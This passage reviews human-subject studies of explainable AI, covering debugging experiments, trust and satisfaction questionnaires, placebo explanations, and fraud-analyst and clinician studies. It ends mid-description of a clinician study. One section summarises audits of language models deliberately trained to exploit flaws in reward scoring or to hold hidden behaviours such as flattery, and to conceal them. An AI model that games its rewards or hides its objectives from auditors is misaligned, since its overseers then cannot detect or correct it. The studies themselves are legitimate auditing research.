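The ridge group scored highest with the smaller set of features and lowest with the larger one, where the SHAP group scored highest. The placebo group should have scored about 50 percent with either set, but it scored about 60 percent with the larger one. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people chose the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, although the instructions warned them not to. That strategy gives the right answer in 60 percent of the comparisons with the larger set and 50 percent with the smaller one. SHAP's advantage with the larger set is therefore better measured against the placebo, where it is about 9 points, than against chance, where it is 19. The ridge and lasso groups also judged different models from the SHAP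 group, so the explanations weren't the only difference between them.

No explanation method beat the same competing method in more than one of these experiments, mainly because researchers rarely repeated a comparison. Heatmaps did slightly better than showing similar reviews in Lai and Tan's experiment, but no other experiment compared the two. Bansal and colleagues compared several kinds of highlighting and found no significant differences between them. In large mazes, highlighting the path beat showing the AI's answer alone in two studies with separate groups of participants, but the same team ran both and used the same kind of maze.

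Highlighting and text are the only pair that two teams compared. In the mazes, people followed wrong advice more often with written directions than with a highlighted path. With the student records, text seemed to lead more people to accept the AI's answer than highlighting did, whether that answer was right or wrong.

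## Experiments in which people look for faults in a model

A credit officer who spots a bad recommendation can overrule it, but the lender's model will make the same mistake with the next applicant. Someone else has to find out what is wrong with the model. Several research teams have tested whether explanations help people find such faults.

If most of the defaults in a lender's records came from one badly run branch, a model trained on those records may treat everyone who applies there as a risk. Researchers can create this kind of fault on purpose by adding a misleading cue to the training data and checking that the model uses it. They then ask participants which inputs matter to the model, or whether they would approve the model. Other experiments use a model without a planted fault and ask people to pick out its wrong outputs. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model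 Debugging* (2021) describes another version, in which people choose which of two models they prefer. The two perform about equally well, but only one has a bug.

These tasks resemble the work of developers and auditors. A developer can run the model on thousands of applications and retrain it, and an auditor can refuse to approve it. A refused applicant sees only one decision, so she could hardly notice that her branch counted against her, and she couldn't fix the model if she did. But many participants were ordinary online workers, which is partly why the experiments below often involve dogs, birds and invented animals.

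### A display of sorted outputs

*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) compared two advanced explanation methods with something much simpler. The researchers generated pictures of two animals made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy. Peeky has a pair of legs pulled in towards the middle of its body, while Stretchy has them pushed outwards. In some pictures the legs are about halfway between these positions, and there the researchers made Stretchies redder and Peekies bluer so that colour would help a model tell them apart. Stretchies also tended to have rounder blocks.

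The researchers changed one attribute at a time to find out what their model had learned. Moving the legs reversed 42 percent of its outputs, and changing the colour reversed 7 percent. Changing the background reversed 3 percent, but in no consistent direction.

Participants had to say whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model. The legs, the colour and the shape of the blocks were relevant, and the background and the animal's posture weren't. Each person studied one of three displays:

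- The sorted display showed 50 pictures in five columns, ordered by the model's output from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. It contained no explanation, so it was a carefully arranged prediction-only condition.
- The counterfactual display showed animals changing step by step as the model's output moved from one answer to the other.
- The concept display grouped pictures that set off the same pattern inside the model and highlighted the regions responsible.

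The researchers kept 192 of the 240 people who finished, removing those whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Attribute | Sorted outputs | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
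| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Counterfactuals didn't do significantly better than the sorted display overall. They helped people find the colour bias, but they also led more people to suspect the background, which the method had also altered very slightly. Twenty-one people noticed this change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered.

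People with the concept display did worse than chance. The highlighting often covered the whole animal, so nobody could tell from it whether colour, shape or posture was responsible. The real gap between this group and the sorted-display group may be even wider, because the researchers removed 21 of the 80 people with the concept display and only 9 of the 80 with the sorted display. They also removed 18 people from the counterfactual group, which probably makes that method look slightly better than it is.

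The sorted display is a strong competitor because it shows the model's behaviour directly. If an attribute matters, its mix of values changes from the left columns to the right ones; otherwise the mix is about the same in every column. People can check any attribute they can see, and the display can't misdescribe the model's reasoning because it doesn't describe that reasoning.

It also has weaknesses. Attributes that change together are hard to separate, and a weak tendency is easy to miss. Some participants, for example, dismissed colour because they had found a few blue Stretchies. Participants also received a list of five attributes to check, whereas a developer has to think of them herself.

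### Telling right outputs from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge individual outputs of models that identify bird species. The explanations came from Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method, and from BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which are models designed to be readable. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree justify an output by matching parts of the photo with prototypes, which are small patches of training photos. The researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations. They ran 19 small studies, each with 50 online workers, and some of the studies used photos of everyday objects.

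In one task, people saw a single output with its explanation and said whether they thought the output was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the right one, so guessing would score 25 percent.

| Method | Believed the model when it was right | Believed the model when it was wrong | Chose the right species of four, when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
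| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People thus believed more than half of the wrong outputs, whichever method explained them. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. But the experiment can't show that the explanations made people more trusting, because it had no group without explanations. With the names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for judging the outputs. Participants may have assumed from the start that the model was usually right.

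The methods also rank differently on the two tasks. Grad-CAM users believed right outputs only 5 points more often than wrong ones, while the gap for ProtoPNet users was 20 points. But Grad-CAM did best when people could compare four explanations side by side.

That advantage disappeared when the model was wrong. Grad-CAM users then chose the right species 26 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing. When asked which species the model had chosen, they got 54 percent right. The heatmaps helped them somewhat to identify the model's answer, but not to decide whether to accept it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had similarly found, in a study of apartment prices, that the people who could predict the model best were no better at correcting it.

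A further problem with prototypes is that people's ratings of how similar two patches looked had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's own similarity scores. Someone who checks the matches by eye is therefore not judging similarity by the measure the model uses.

### Bugs, and cues that nobody mentioned

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) had 54 people act as quality testers for a company selling a model that recognises dog breeds. The testers saw photos, the model's outputs and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale.

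Testers firmly rejected a model trained on wrongly labelled photos, with median ratings of 1 or 2 depending on the heatmap method. But most said this was because the outputs were wrong, which they could see without a heatmap. It was harder to find the fault in a model that relied on the background, because its outputs showed fewer signs of it. Most testers noticed that the heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the photo, yet the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, and some people still recommended the model. This experiment also had no group without heatmaps. The researchers add that people might rely less on the outputs in a subject they know less about than dogs.

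Their next experiment did include such a group. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They warned only some participants about possible misleading cues. SmoothGrad produces heatmaps. TCAV measures how much an output depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. Influence functions list the training examples that most affected an output. The table shows the median recommendation on the same five-point scale.

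| Explanation | No warning: sound model | No warning: faulty model | Warning: sound model | Warning: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that none of the explanations led people to reject the faulty model without a warning, and that only TCAV did with one. This is right, but it slightly understates how much the explanations helped. People with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, whether or not they were warned, while people without any explanation never rated it lower. The difference was mostly too small to stop a bad model from going on sale. Influence functions seem to have made people lukewarm about every model.

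Calculations in the same paper suggest why an unknown cue is so hard to find. The researchers trained a model to sort X-rays of hands into five age groups, after adding a hospital's tag to all the X-rays in the pre-puberty group. The faulty model's heatmap highlights the tag if an X-ray has one but otherwise gives no clear sign that anything is wrong, so a developer has to happen to check an X-ray with the tag. Heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag for models that ignored it, which would lead a developer to suspect a fault that isn't there. When the cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, none of the methods revealed it reliably.

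*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. Its evidence is a computed score, which can't show that a person would notice those cues.

### What a single unit responds to

Some developers look for faults inside the network. A network consists of many units that each respond more strongly to some inputs than to others, and developers would want to know about a unit that responds to hospital tags. A popular way to find out what a unit responds to is feature visualization, in which a computer starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the unit responds as strongly as possible. The resulting pictures are often striking and dreamlike. Another way, which takes less computation, is to look up the real photos that the unit responds to most.

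Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared synthetic pictures with real photos in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants studied pictures for one unit, then chose which of two new photos would produce the stronger response. They got 82 percent right with synthetic pictures and 92 percent with real photos, while people with no pictures were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The first experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 gave the same ranking. Specialists in such networks did no better than lay people.

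Both kinds of picture clearly helped, but the question was about as easy as the researchers could make it, since the two new photos came from opposite extremes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder one in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photo that a unit responds to strongly, covered a different patch in each of two copies, and asked which copy would still get the stronger response. Online workers got 60 percent right with no pictures to study, about 67 percent with synthetic ones, and 66 or 67 percent with real photos. Both kinds of picture helped, but only slightly, and the synthetic ones had no advantage over real photos.

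In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the easier test with more than 1,900 people and nine networks. For every network, people scored higher with real photos, at around 80 percent, than with synthetic pictures. Larger and more accurate networks were no easier to understand than one from almost a decade earlier.

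The researchers then made the test slightly harder for two of the networks by using photos that produced very strong or very weak responses instead of the most extreme ones. Scores fell sharply, and with synthetic pictures they dropped almost to chance. People had apparently learned what activates a unit most strongly but not how it responds to other inputs. This matters for finding faults because a model in use mostly receives ordinary inputs.

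### Tools for reading a language model's internals

Newer tools detect patterns spread over many units, often with a sparse autoencoder like the one in Guo and colleagues' simulated audit. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known test with people in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the automated scoring used in training, then asked four teams who didn't know this to investigate it. Three teams found the hidden objective. The fourth had access to neither the model's internals nor the training data, so its failure doesn't show that reading the internals made the difference.

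In most studies from 2026, researchers watched people use a tool but had no comparison group working without it. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, gave five PhD students half an hour with a model that sorts news articles by topic. Their tool ranks the model's internal patterns by how often the model is wrong when each pattern is active. The students liked the rankings, but the tool showed only snippets of each article, so they sometimes couldn't tell whether the model or the article's official label was wrong.

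In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) had eight machine-learning practitioners investigate CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Participants first saw which internal patterns had contributed to an output, and later could strengthen or weaken those patterns. In one task, words written on a picture overrode what the picture showed. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the model's answer towards a lower-status job. Seven of the eight participants identified the first fault and all eight identified the second.

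All eight participants also corrected both faults, including some who hadn't worked out the cause. This is encouraging for people who need a quick repair, but it suggests that a repair isn't reliable evidence of understanding. Everyone used the tool in the same order and could see the correct answers, so the researchers don't attribute the changes in people's reasoning to the controls alone.

*PatchLens* (2026) does compare two groups with different tools, and only one of the tools includes techniques for examining a model's internals. But it measures what newcomers learn about how language models generate text, not whether they can find faults. So none of these studies shows that people find more faults in a language model when they have a tool for reading its internals.

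Experiments with automated investigators give a rough idea of what to expect from people. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have a hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to avoid admitting it. A language model then investigated each one and made ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0 percent with the best extra tool, which generated many varied prompts without reading the model's internals. Tools that did read or alter internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one of the easier groups of models and made almost no difference on harder ones. Sometimes the investigator had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion, which could happen to people too.

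Even these modest gains may not carry over to faults that nobody planted. The tools for reading internals that gave no benefit in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment on real conversations had helped in earlier tests with implanted behaviours. Their output usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but when the researchers checked one tool, its output explicitly connected the two in only 0.6 percent of the cases where the connection was real.

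## What people say about explanations and what they can do with them

The PhD students who tried Kerrigan and colleagues' tool liked it, but the researchers didn't measure whether the students found more faults with it. Opinions are easier to collect than test results, because nobody has to design a task or know the right answers, but they can mislead. In Hong and Roth's experiment, self-explanations made students much more confident in their predictions but barely more accurate.

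### How researchers measure opinions

Researchers usually ask people how strongly they agree with a list of statements. In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues wrote eight such statements to measure satisfaction with an explanation, which they define as how well people feel they understand the system. *Features of Explainability* (2022) words two of them as "This explanation of how the app works is satisfying" and "This explanation of the app shows me how accurate the app is". *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) uses nearly the same eight.

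To validate a questionnaire, researchers check that it measures what it is meant to measure. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a research meeting whether each statement in their questionnaire was essential, useful or unnecessary, and dropped a ninth statement that many found confusing. Eight volunteers then rated good and deliberately bad explanations of things like cruise control. They rated the good ones higher, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. This is weak evidence, especially since the bad explanations contained false statements and irrelevant details, whereas real explanation methods probably differ in subtler ways.

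The most common trust questionnaire has been tested more thoroughly. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in 2000 for automated systems in general, with seven statements about trust, such as "I am confident in the AI" in today's wording, and five about distrust. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) had 1,485 people watch videos of self-driving cars and chatbots, some behaving well and others badly. The bad chatbot got basic facts wrong, such as saying that 50 is bigger than 5,000. People trusted the well-behaved systems much more, so the questionnaire can at least detect a large difference. But the single score that Jian and colleagues had proposed for all twelve statements fitted the answers poorly, and separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better.

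Many researchers reword or translate validated questionnaires, and the new version may not work as well. One check is Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people answer related statements consistently. Scharowski and colleagues found an alpha of 0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust in their test. The values were only 0.73 and 0.68 for the German trust questionnaire in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025).

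Some researchers ask people a single question, and others use a forced choice, in which people pick the better of two explanations. A forced choice shows which explanation people prefer, but they may have found both useless.

### Ratings and performance in the same experiment

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether people's ratings of explanations predict how well they perform with them. Participants looked at photos of 24 meals. For each one, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, and it was right 75 percent of the time. The explanation was four photos of similar meals for half of the meals, and a list of the ingredients the AI had supposedly recognised for the other half.

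In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 65 people saw the AI's answer with an explanation and then made the judgement themselves.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the AI more with similar meals | 58% | 35% |
| Trusted the AI more with ingredient lists | 42% | 65% |
| Right with similar meals, when the AI made a mistake | 40% | 63% |
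| Right with ingredient lists, when the AI made a mistake | 41% | 48% |

The explanations were almost the same in both experiments, but the first group preferred the similar meals and the second preferred the lists, so a researcher's choice between them would have depended on which group they asked. The second group's preference was also a poor guide to performance, since people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with the lists. However, they did about equally well with both explanations when the AI was right, and their total accuracy didn't differ significantly.

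Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the reversal. People who have to predict the AI's answer must study the explanation, so they prefer the one that is easier to use. People judging a meal can skip the explanation, and may take a demanding one as a sign of competence. When the researchers asked 11 other people to think aloud while judging meals, eight preferred the similar meals. Perhaps talking about the explanations made them pay more attention, in which case the way researchers collect opinions can change those opinions.

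*Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023) found a similar gap with a simulated self-driving car. In the study, 231 online workers watched short clips of the car and predicted what it would do next, first without an explanation and then with one. The explanation presented the car's decision rules as a decision tree, a computer program, a text or a simplified version of that text. People rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, but those given the tree predicted more of the car's actions correctly.

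These results are averages, and the tree's advantage depended on the reader. People with little computer science experience did relatively better with the simplified text, so some of those who liked the text may have been right about what helped them.

In the third comparison, people's ratings didn't favour any method. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) showed 166 technology graduates heatmaps from Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation, which mostly highlights edges. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants saw three photos with heatmaps and estimated how often the classifier was right about that kind. They then predicted which of six new photos it would classify correctly.

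| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about new photos | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best result on computed scores, out of seven | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Neither satisfaction nor trust differed significantly between the three methods. People estimated the system's accuracy best with Grad-CAM, but Guided Backpropagation did best on most of the computed scores, including two of the three for faithfulness. What people could do differed little between the methods, and without a group that saw no heatmaps, the experiment can't show whether any of them helped. But people were about equally satisfied with all three methods while their estimates were off by around 20 points, which is a reason to be wary of the questionnaire statement about whether an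 explanation shows how accurate a system is.

### Trust in explanations that say nothing

Explanations increase people's trust in a system, as developers often hope, but only slightly on average. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. If the relationship is linear, explainability accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in trust. The results also differed between studies far more than chance would produce, so the average is a poor predictor for any particular explanation. Kares and colleagues cite a similar finding from Rong and colleagues' survey, in which only about half of the studies that compared explanations with placebos or with no explanation found that explanations increased trust.

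When trust does rise, the explanation's content may not be the cause. Dinu and colleagues used random numbers as a placebo to test people's choices. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested trust using sentences that explained nothing. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch.

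Ten people got no explanations, and ten got placebo explanations such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read that the app used the mother's age, weight and height to calculate her nutritional needs, and saw how certain each recommendation was.

| Number of people out of ten who | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
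| Agreed that they felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eight people felt they understood the algorithm after reading sentences that contained no information about it. The groups had only ten people each, so the exact numbers mean little, and Eiband and colleagues didn't test them for significance. One of the placebos also stated that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. This doesn't explain the algorithm, but it is a reason to choose the salad, and the four people in the placebo group who chose it said they wanted the best result for the mother.

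Empty or misleading explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some saw an AI's prediction with a "bogus" explanation, which sounded plausible but didn't reflect how the AI worked. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation. People mostly relied on their own intuition, perhaps because many feel able to judge a pop song but not a calorie calculation.

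### Why more trust can be bad

People who trust a model more will probably follow its advice more often. As the example of the 100 reviews showed, that makes them more accurate if most of the advice is right and less accurate if most of it is wrong. A trust questionnaire gives the same result in both cases.

Scharowski and colleagues argue that explanations should produce calibrated trust, which matches how trustworthy the system is, so people should distrust a bad system. But *Features of Explainability* includes "I can count on it to be correct all the time" among its trust statements. Anyone who understands a fallible model should disagree, so an explanation that taught people about the model's mistakes would lower the trust score.

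Researchers need at least two models of known quality to test whether an explanation helps people calibrate their trust. A good explanation should increase trust in the better model or reduce trust in the worse one. Adebayo and colleagues similarly asked people whether they would recommend each of two dog-breed classifiers, one sound and one faulty.

An explanation can also change people's opinion of a model even when the model stays the same. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. Explanations that make people trust a model too much are more dangerous. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten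 times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

### Two preference studies from 2026

Researchers still run studies that measure only preferences. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey from Zofia Frackowiak's master's thesis. The 148 respondents looked at animal photos with up to six explanations each and picked up to two favourites. ProtoPNet, one of the prototype models from the bird-species experiment, got 1,045 points. ACE, which looks for recurring visual concepts, got 763, and RISE, which hides random parts of the photo to see which ones matter, got 643.

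The preferred method depended on the animal and on the respondent's experience. ACE won for the bison and almost tied for the elephant. People who had used explanation methods before tended to prefer ProtoPNet, while those new to them preferred ACE.

Respondents had also said which body parts they considered important for recognising each animal, and their favourite explanations often matched these answers. For example, those who voted for ProtoPNet tended to expect stripes on tigers and zebras. People seem to like explanations that agree with how they would recognise the animal. They would therefore probably dislike a faithful explanation if the classifier relied on the background, as with the huskies in the snow.

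The other study, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026), tried to make explanations clearer by changing which inputs the model uses. The researchers first asked people how well they understood each input in two datasets, one about customers leaving a telephone company and the other about whether someone smokes. For each dataset, they trained one model on the five most informative inputs and another on the five that people understood best among the eight or nine most informative. In the smoking data, the second model used age and weight instead of two blood measurements. The models were about equally accurate.

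The researchers then turned SHAP figures for both models into sentences. Sixty people saw the sentences side by side and chose the ones they understood better. They chose the sentences with familiar inputs in 185 of 300 comparisons for the telephone data and 200 of 300 for the smoking data. Another 59 people rated the explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. They rated those with familiar inputs only 1.03 and 0.08 points higher, and neither difference was significant.

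One reason for the discrepancy is that some people give everything high ratings and others give everything low ones. Differences between raters accounted for 55 percent of the remaining variation in the telephone ratings and 80 percent in the smoking ratings. How generously a person rates in general doesn't affect a side-by-side comparison. But a forced choice can make a tiny difference look important. If everyone found one explanation slightly clearer, it would win every comparison, even though the two would get almost the same rating.

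Rossberg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated their rating scale, and that they measured whether people felt they understood the explanations, not whether they did. Most people know what "weight" means, but they can't tell from that how the model uses it to identify smokers.

### Questions that ratings can answer

Ratings are good evidence about whether people will put up with an explanation. An officer who finds an attribution tiresome may close the window and get no help from it. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the most direct way to evaluate a system may be to see how easily its intended users adopt it. Ratings are easier to collect but are weaker evidence. Tambwekar and Gombolay asked people whether they intended to use the explained system, and people gave higher ratings with the simplified text than with the program. These ratings are probably some evidence about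 adoption, but the researchers didn't track what people later used.

Comments can also show what went wrong. One of Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants called the program "functionally useless" for the task, and another complained that the simplified text used separate sentences for left and right when one would have been enough. A low prediction score would have shown that these people were struggling, but not what to fix. Frackowiak learned from a pilot study that the methods' different graphical styles were confusing people, and redrew all the explanations in one style before the main survey.

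Ratings can also reveal false confidence when combined with a test. If people say they understand a model but can't predict it, the explanation may be more dangerous than one that leaves them knowing they are confused, because people who think they understand have no reason to ask for help. If two explanations lead to equally good decisions, including when the model is wrong, it makes sense to use the one people prefer.

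## Studies of professionals doing their own work

Most participants in the experiments described so far were online workers or students. They knew little about the task, and a wrong answer cost them a small bonus at most. A credit officer or a radiologist differs from them in ways that could make an explanation more or less useful.

Chen, Feng and colleagues argued that people need some knowledge of a task before a model's reasons can help them decide. Professionals have plenty, but they may already have noticed whatever the explanation points to, in which case they gain less from it. They also work against the clock, so an explanation that takes ten seconds to read slows them down. And some of their mistakes are much worse than others, so the share of right answers may be a poor measure of how well they do their job.

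Professionals are also hard to recruit. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), Chen and Talwalkar recall that fraud analysts had to take time away from their daily work to participate in one study. That study had three participants. Three people are too few to split into comparison groups, so each has to work in every condition, and the results may reflect their personal habits or the order of the conditions.

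Even the experiments below differ from real work, because they all used past or invented cases, where a wrong answer could not harm a customer or patient.

### Three fraud analysts, tested twice

An online shop uses a model to score each purchase for its risk of fraud. The shop automatically approves low-risk purchases and declines high-risk ones, and analysts review most of those in between. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three of these analysts judge past purchases. They first saw only the details of each purchase, then also the model's score, and finally the score with an explanation. The explanation listed the six inputs that mattered most according to LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which is a method for models built from decision trees.

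The model's score made the analysts faster but lowered their accuracy from 62 to 51 percent. Explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy, although the gain over the score alone wasn't statistically significant. With every explanation method, the analysts were still less accurate than without the model's help.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under conditions more like their job. Half of the purchases in the first experiment had been fraudulent, whereas the new sample had the true fraud rate of 15 percent. Analysts could now pass a suspicious case to a senior colleague. The researchers also added two placebo explanations, one listing random inputs and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in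 the time of purchase.

The main measure was now money. The researchers assumed that approving a genuine $100 purchase is worth $400 to the shop, because the customer will probably come back. Wrongly declining it costs $80 on average, since many customers pay another way and most return. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300, partly because it attracts more fraud. The table shows the share of possible revenue lost to the analysts' mistakes.

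| What the analysts saw | Right, 2021 | Right, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per case, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random inputs | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
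| With irrelevant inputs | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

This time, the score made the analysts both faster and more accurate. It hardly changed the revenue lost, because it mainly stopped them from declining genuine purchases, which costs less than approving fraudulent ones. Adding explanations did not measurably improve accuracy or revenue, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts down. The analysts did about as well with random inputs as with real explanations.

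The fraud rate accounts for part of the change. Someone who approved everything would have been right 50 percent of the time in the first experiment and 85 percent in the second, which is better than the analysts did in any condition. If only 15 percent of the purchases in the first experiment had been fraudulent, and the analysts had still caught the same share of frauds and declined the same share of genuine purchases, their accuracy would have been about 77 percent with the details only, 72 percent with the score, and 78 to 80 percent with explanations. Accuracy would then have been higher with explanations than with the details alone, whereas in the actual experiment it was lower.

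This doesn't explain why the score lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect little fraud may judge badly when half the cases are fraudulent. The difference could also be chance, since the first experiment had only 200 purchases in each of the two conditions without explanations.

The second experiment is better, but it can't rule out a modest benefit. Each condition had 500 purchases, only about 75 of them fraudulent. The explanations also came last, and the researchers suspect that the analysts gradually learned to ignore them.

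Explanations made the analysts feel more confident. They were sure of their decision in 24 percent of cases with the score alone and in 27 to 36 percent with real explanations, but they passed about as many cases to senior colleagues either way. In interviews, they said the explanations showed them where to look. They also wanted to know how the highlighted inputs related to past decisions, and suggested rearranging the screen so that they didn't have to scan the whole purchase.

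### Methods that give different reasons

The reasons shown to the analysts depended on the explanation method. In the first experiment, the lists from SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53 percent of their inputs, or about three out of six. Across all its explanations, LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 inputs, while TreeInterpreter used 107. One input appeared in nearly 90 percent of LIME's explanations.

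Caraker and colleagues showed that the reasons given for a model's decisions can change when a lender retrains the model. Here only the explanation method changed, while the model and the purchase stayed the same. The results can differ without any method being wrong, because the methods define an input's contribution differently. But an analyst who sees two different lists can't tell from them which one to act on.

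Jesus and colleagues sensibly propose choosing the method that helps people most at their real task, but their experiment didn't clearly show which method that was. The analysts decided fastest with TreeInterpreter, while their accuracy didn't differ significantly between methods. In the second experiment, no measure of performance differed significantly between the three methods.

The analysts' own ratings were also inconclusive. They rated LIME lowest for helping them decide faster in the first experiment, but were sure of their decisions most often with LIME in the second. The questions were different, and confidence tended to rise during the second experiment, so the order of the conditions may have affected the answers.

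### A tool made for one task

Talwalkar's group also studied how conference organisers match submitted papers with reviewers. Software scores how similar each reviewer's past work is to the submission, and an organiser makes the final choice. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a simplified version of this task on 271 online workers. The participants were lay people, but the task resembles a professional one.

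Participants read a short news summary and had three minutes to decide which of three articles it came from. Each article had a similarity score. On the hard questions, the three articles were about the same topic and differed only in details. The highest-scoring article was the right one on only a third of these questions.

| What people saw on hard questions | Right |
|---|---|
| Scores only | 46.6% |
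| Scores and SHAP highlights | 35.2% |
| Scores and highlighted key sentences from a summarising program | 36.7% |
| Scores and highlights made for this task | 58.6% |

The researchers' own tool highlighted the sentences in the article that were most similar to each sentence of the summary. For example, one summary mentioned that a volcanic eruption had raised river levels, a detail that appeared only in the right article. The tool highlighted this detail clearly, but SHAP didn't. SHAP showed which words had produced the score, and on these questions the score was no more accurate than guessing.

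Most people in every group still said the highlights were helpful, including those whom the highlights had made less accurate. Kim and colleagues note that Kaur and colleagues reported a similar mismatch with other tools in 2020.

Chen and Talwalkar conclude from the fraud and matching studies that researchers should build tools for particular tasks instead of relying on general explanation methods. The matching result supports this only where the model is weak, because the groups did about equally well on easy questions, where the right article always had the highest score. Unlike the participants, real organisers also deal with much longer documents and know the field.

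### Doctors with right and wrong advice

Medical experiments have had far more professional participants. In one, run from April 2022 to January 2023, 457 clinicians in 13 American states diagnosed the causes of patients' acute respiratory failure from their symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. They were right 73.0 percent of the time without AI. They then saw outputs from a standard AI model for three patients and from a deliberately biased one for three others. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap on the X-ray.

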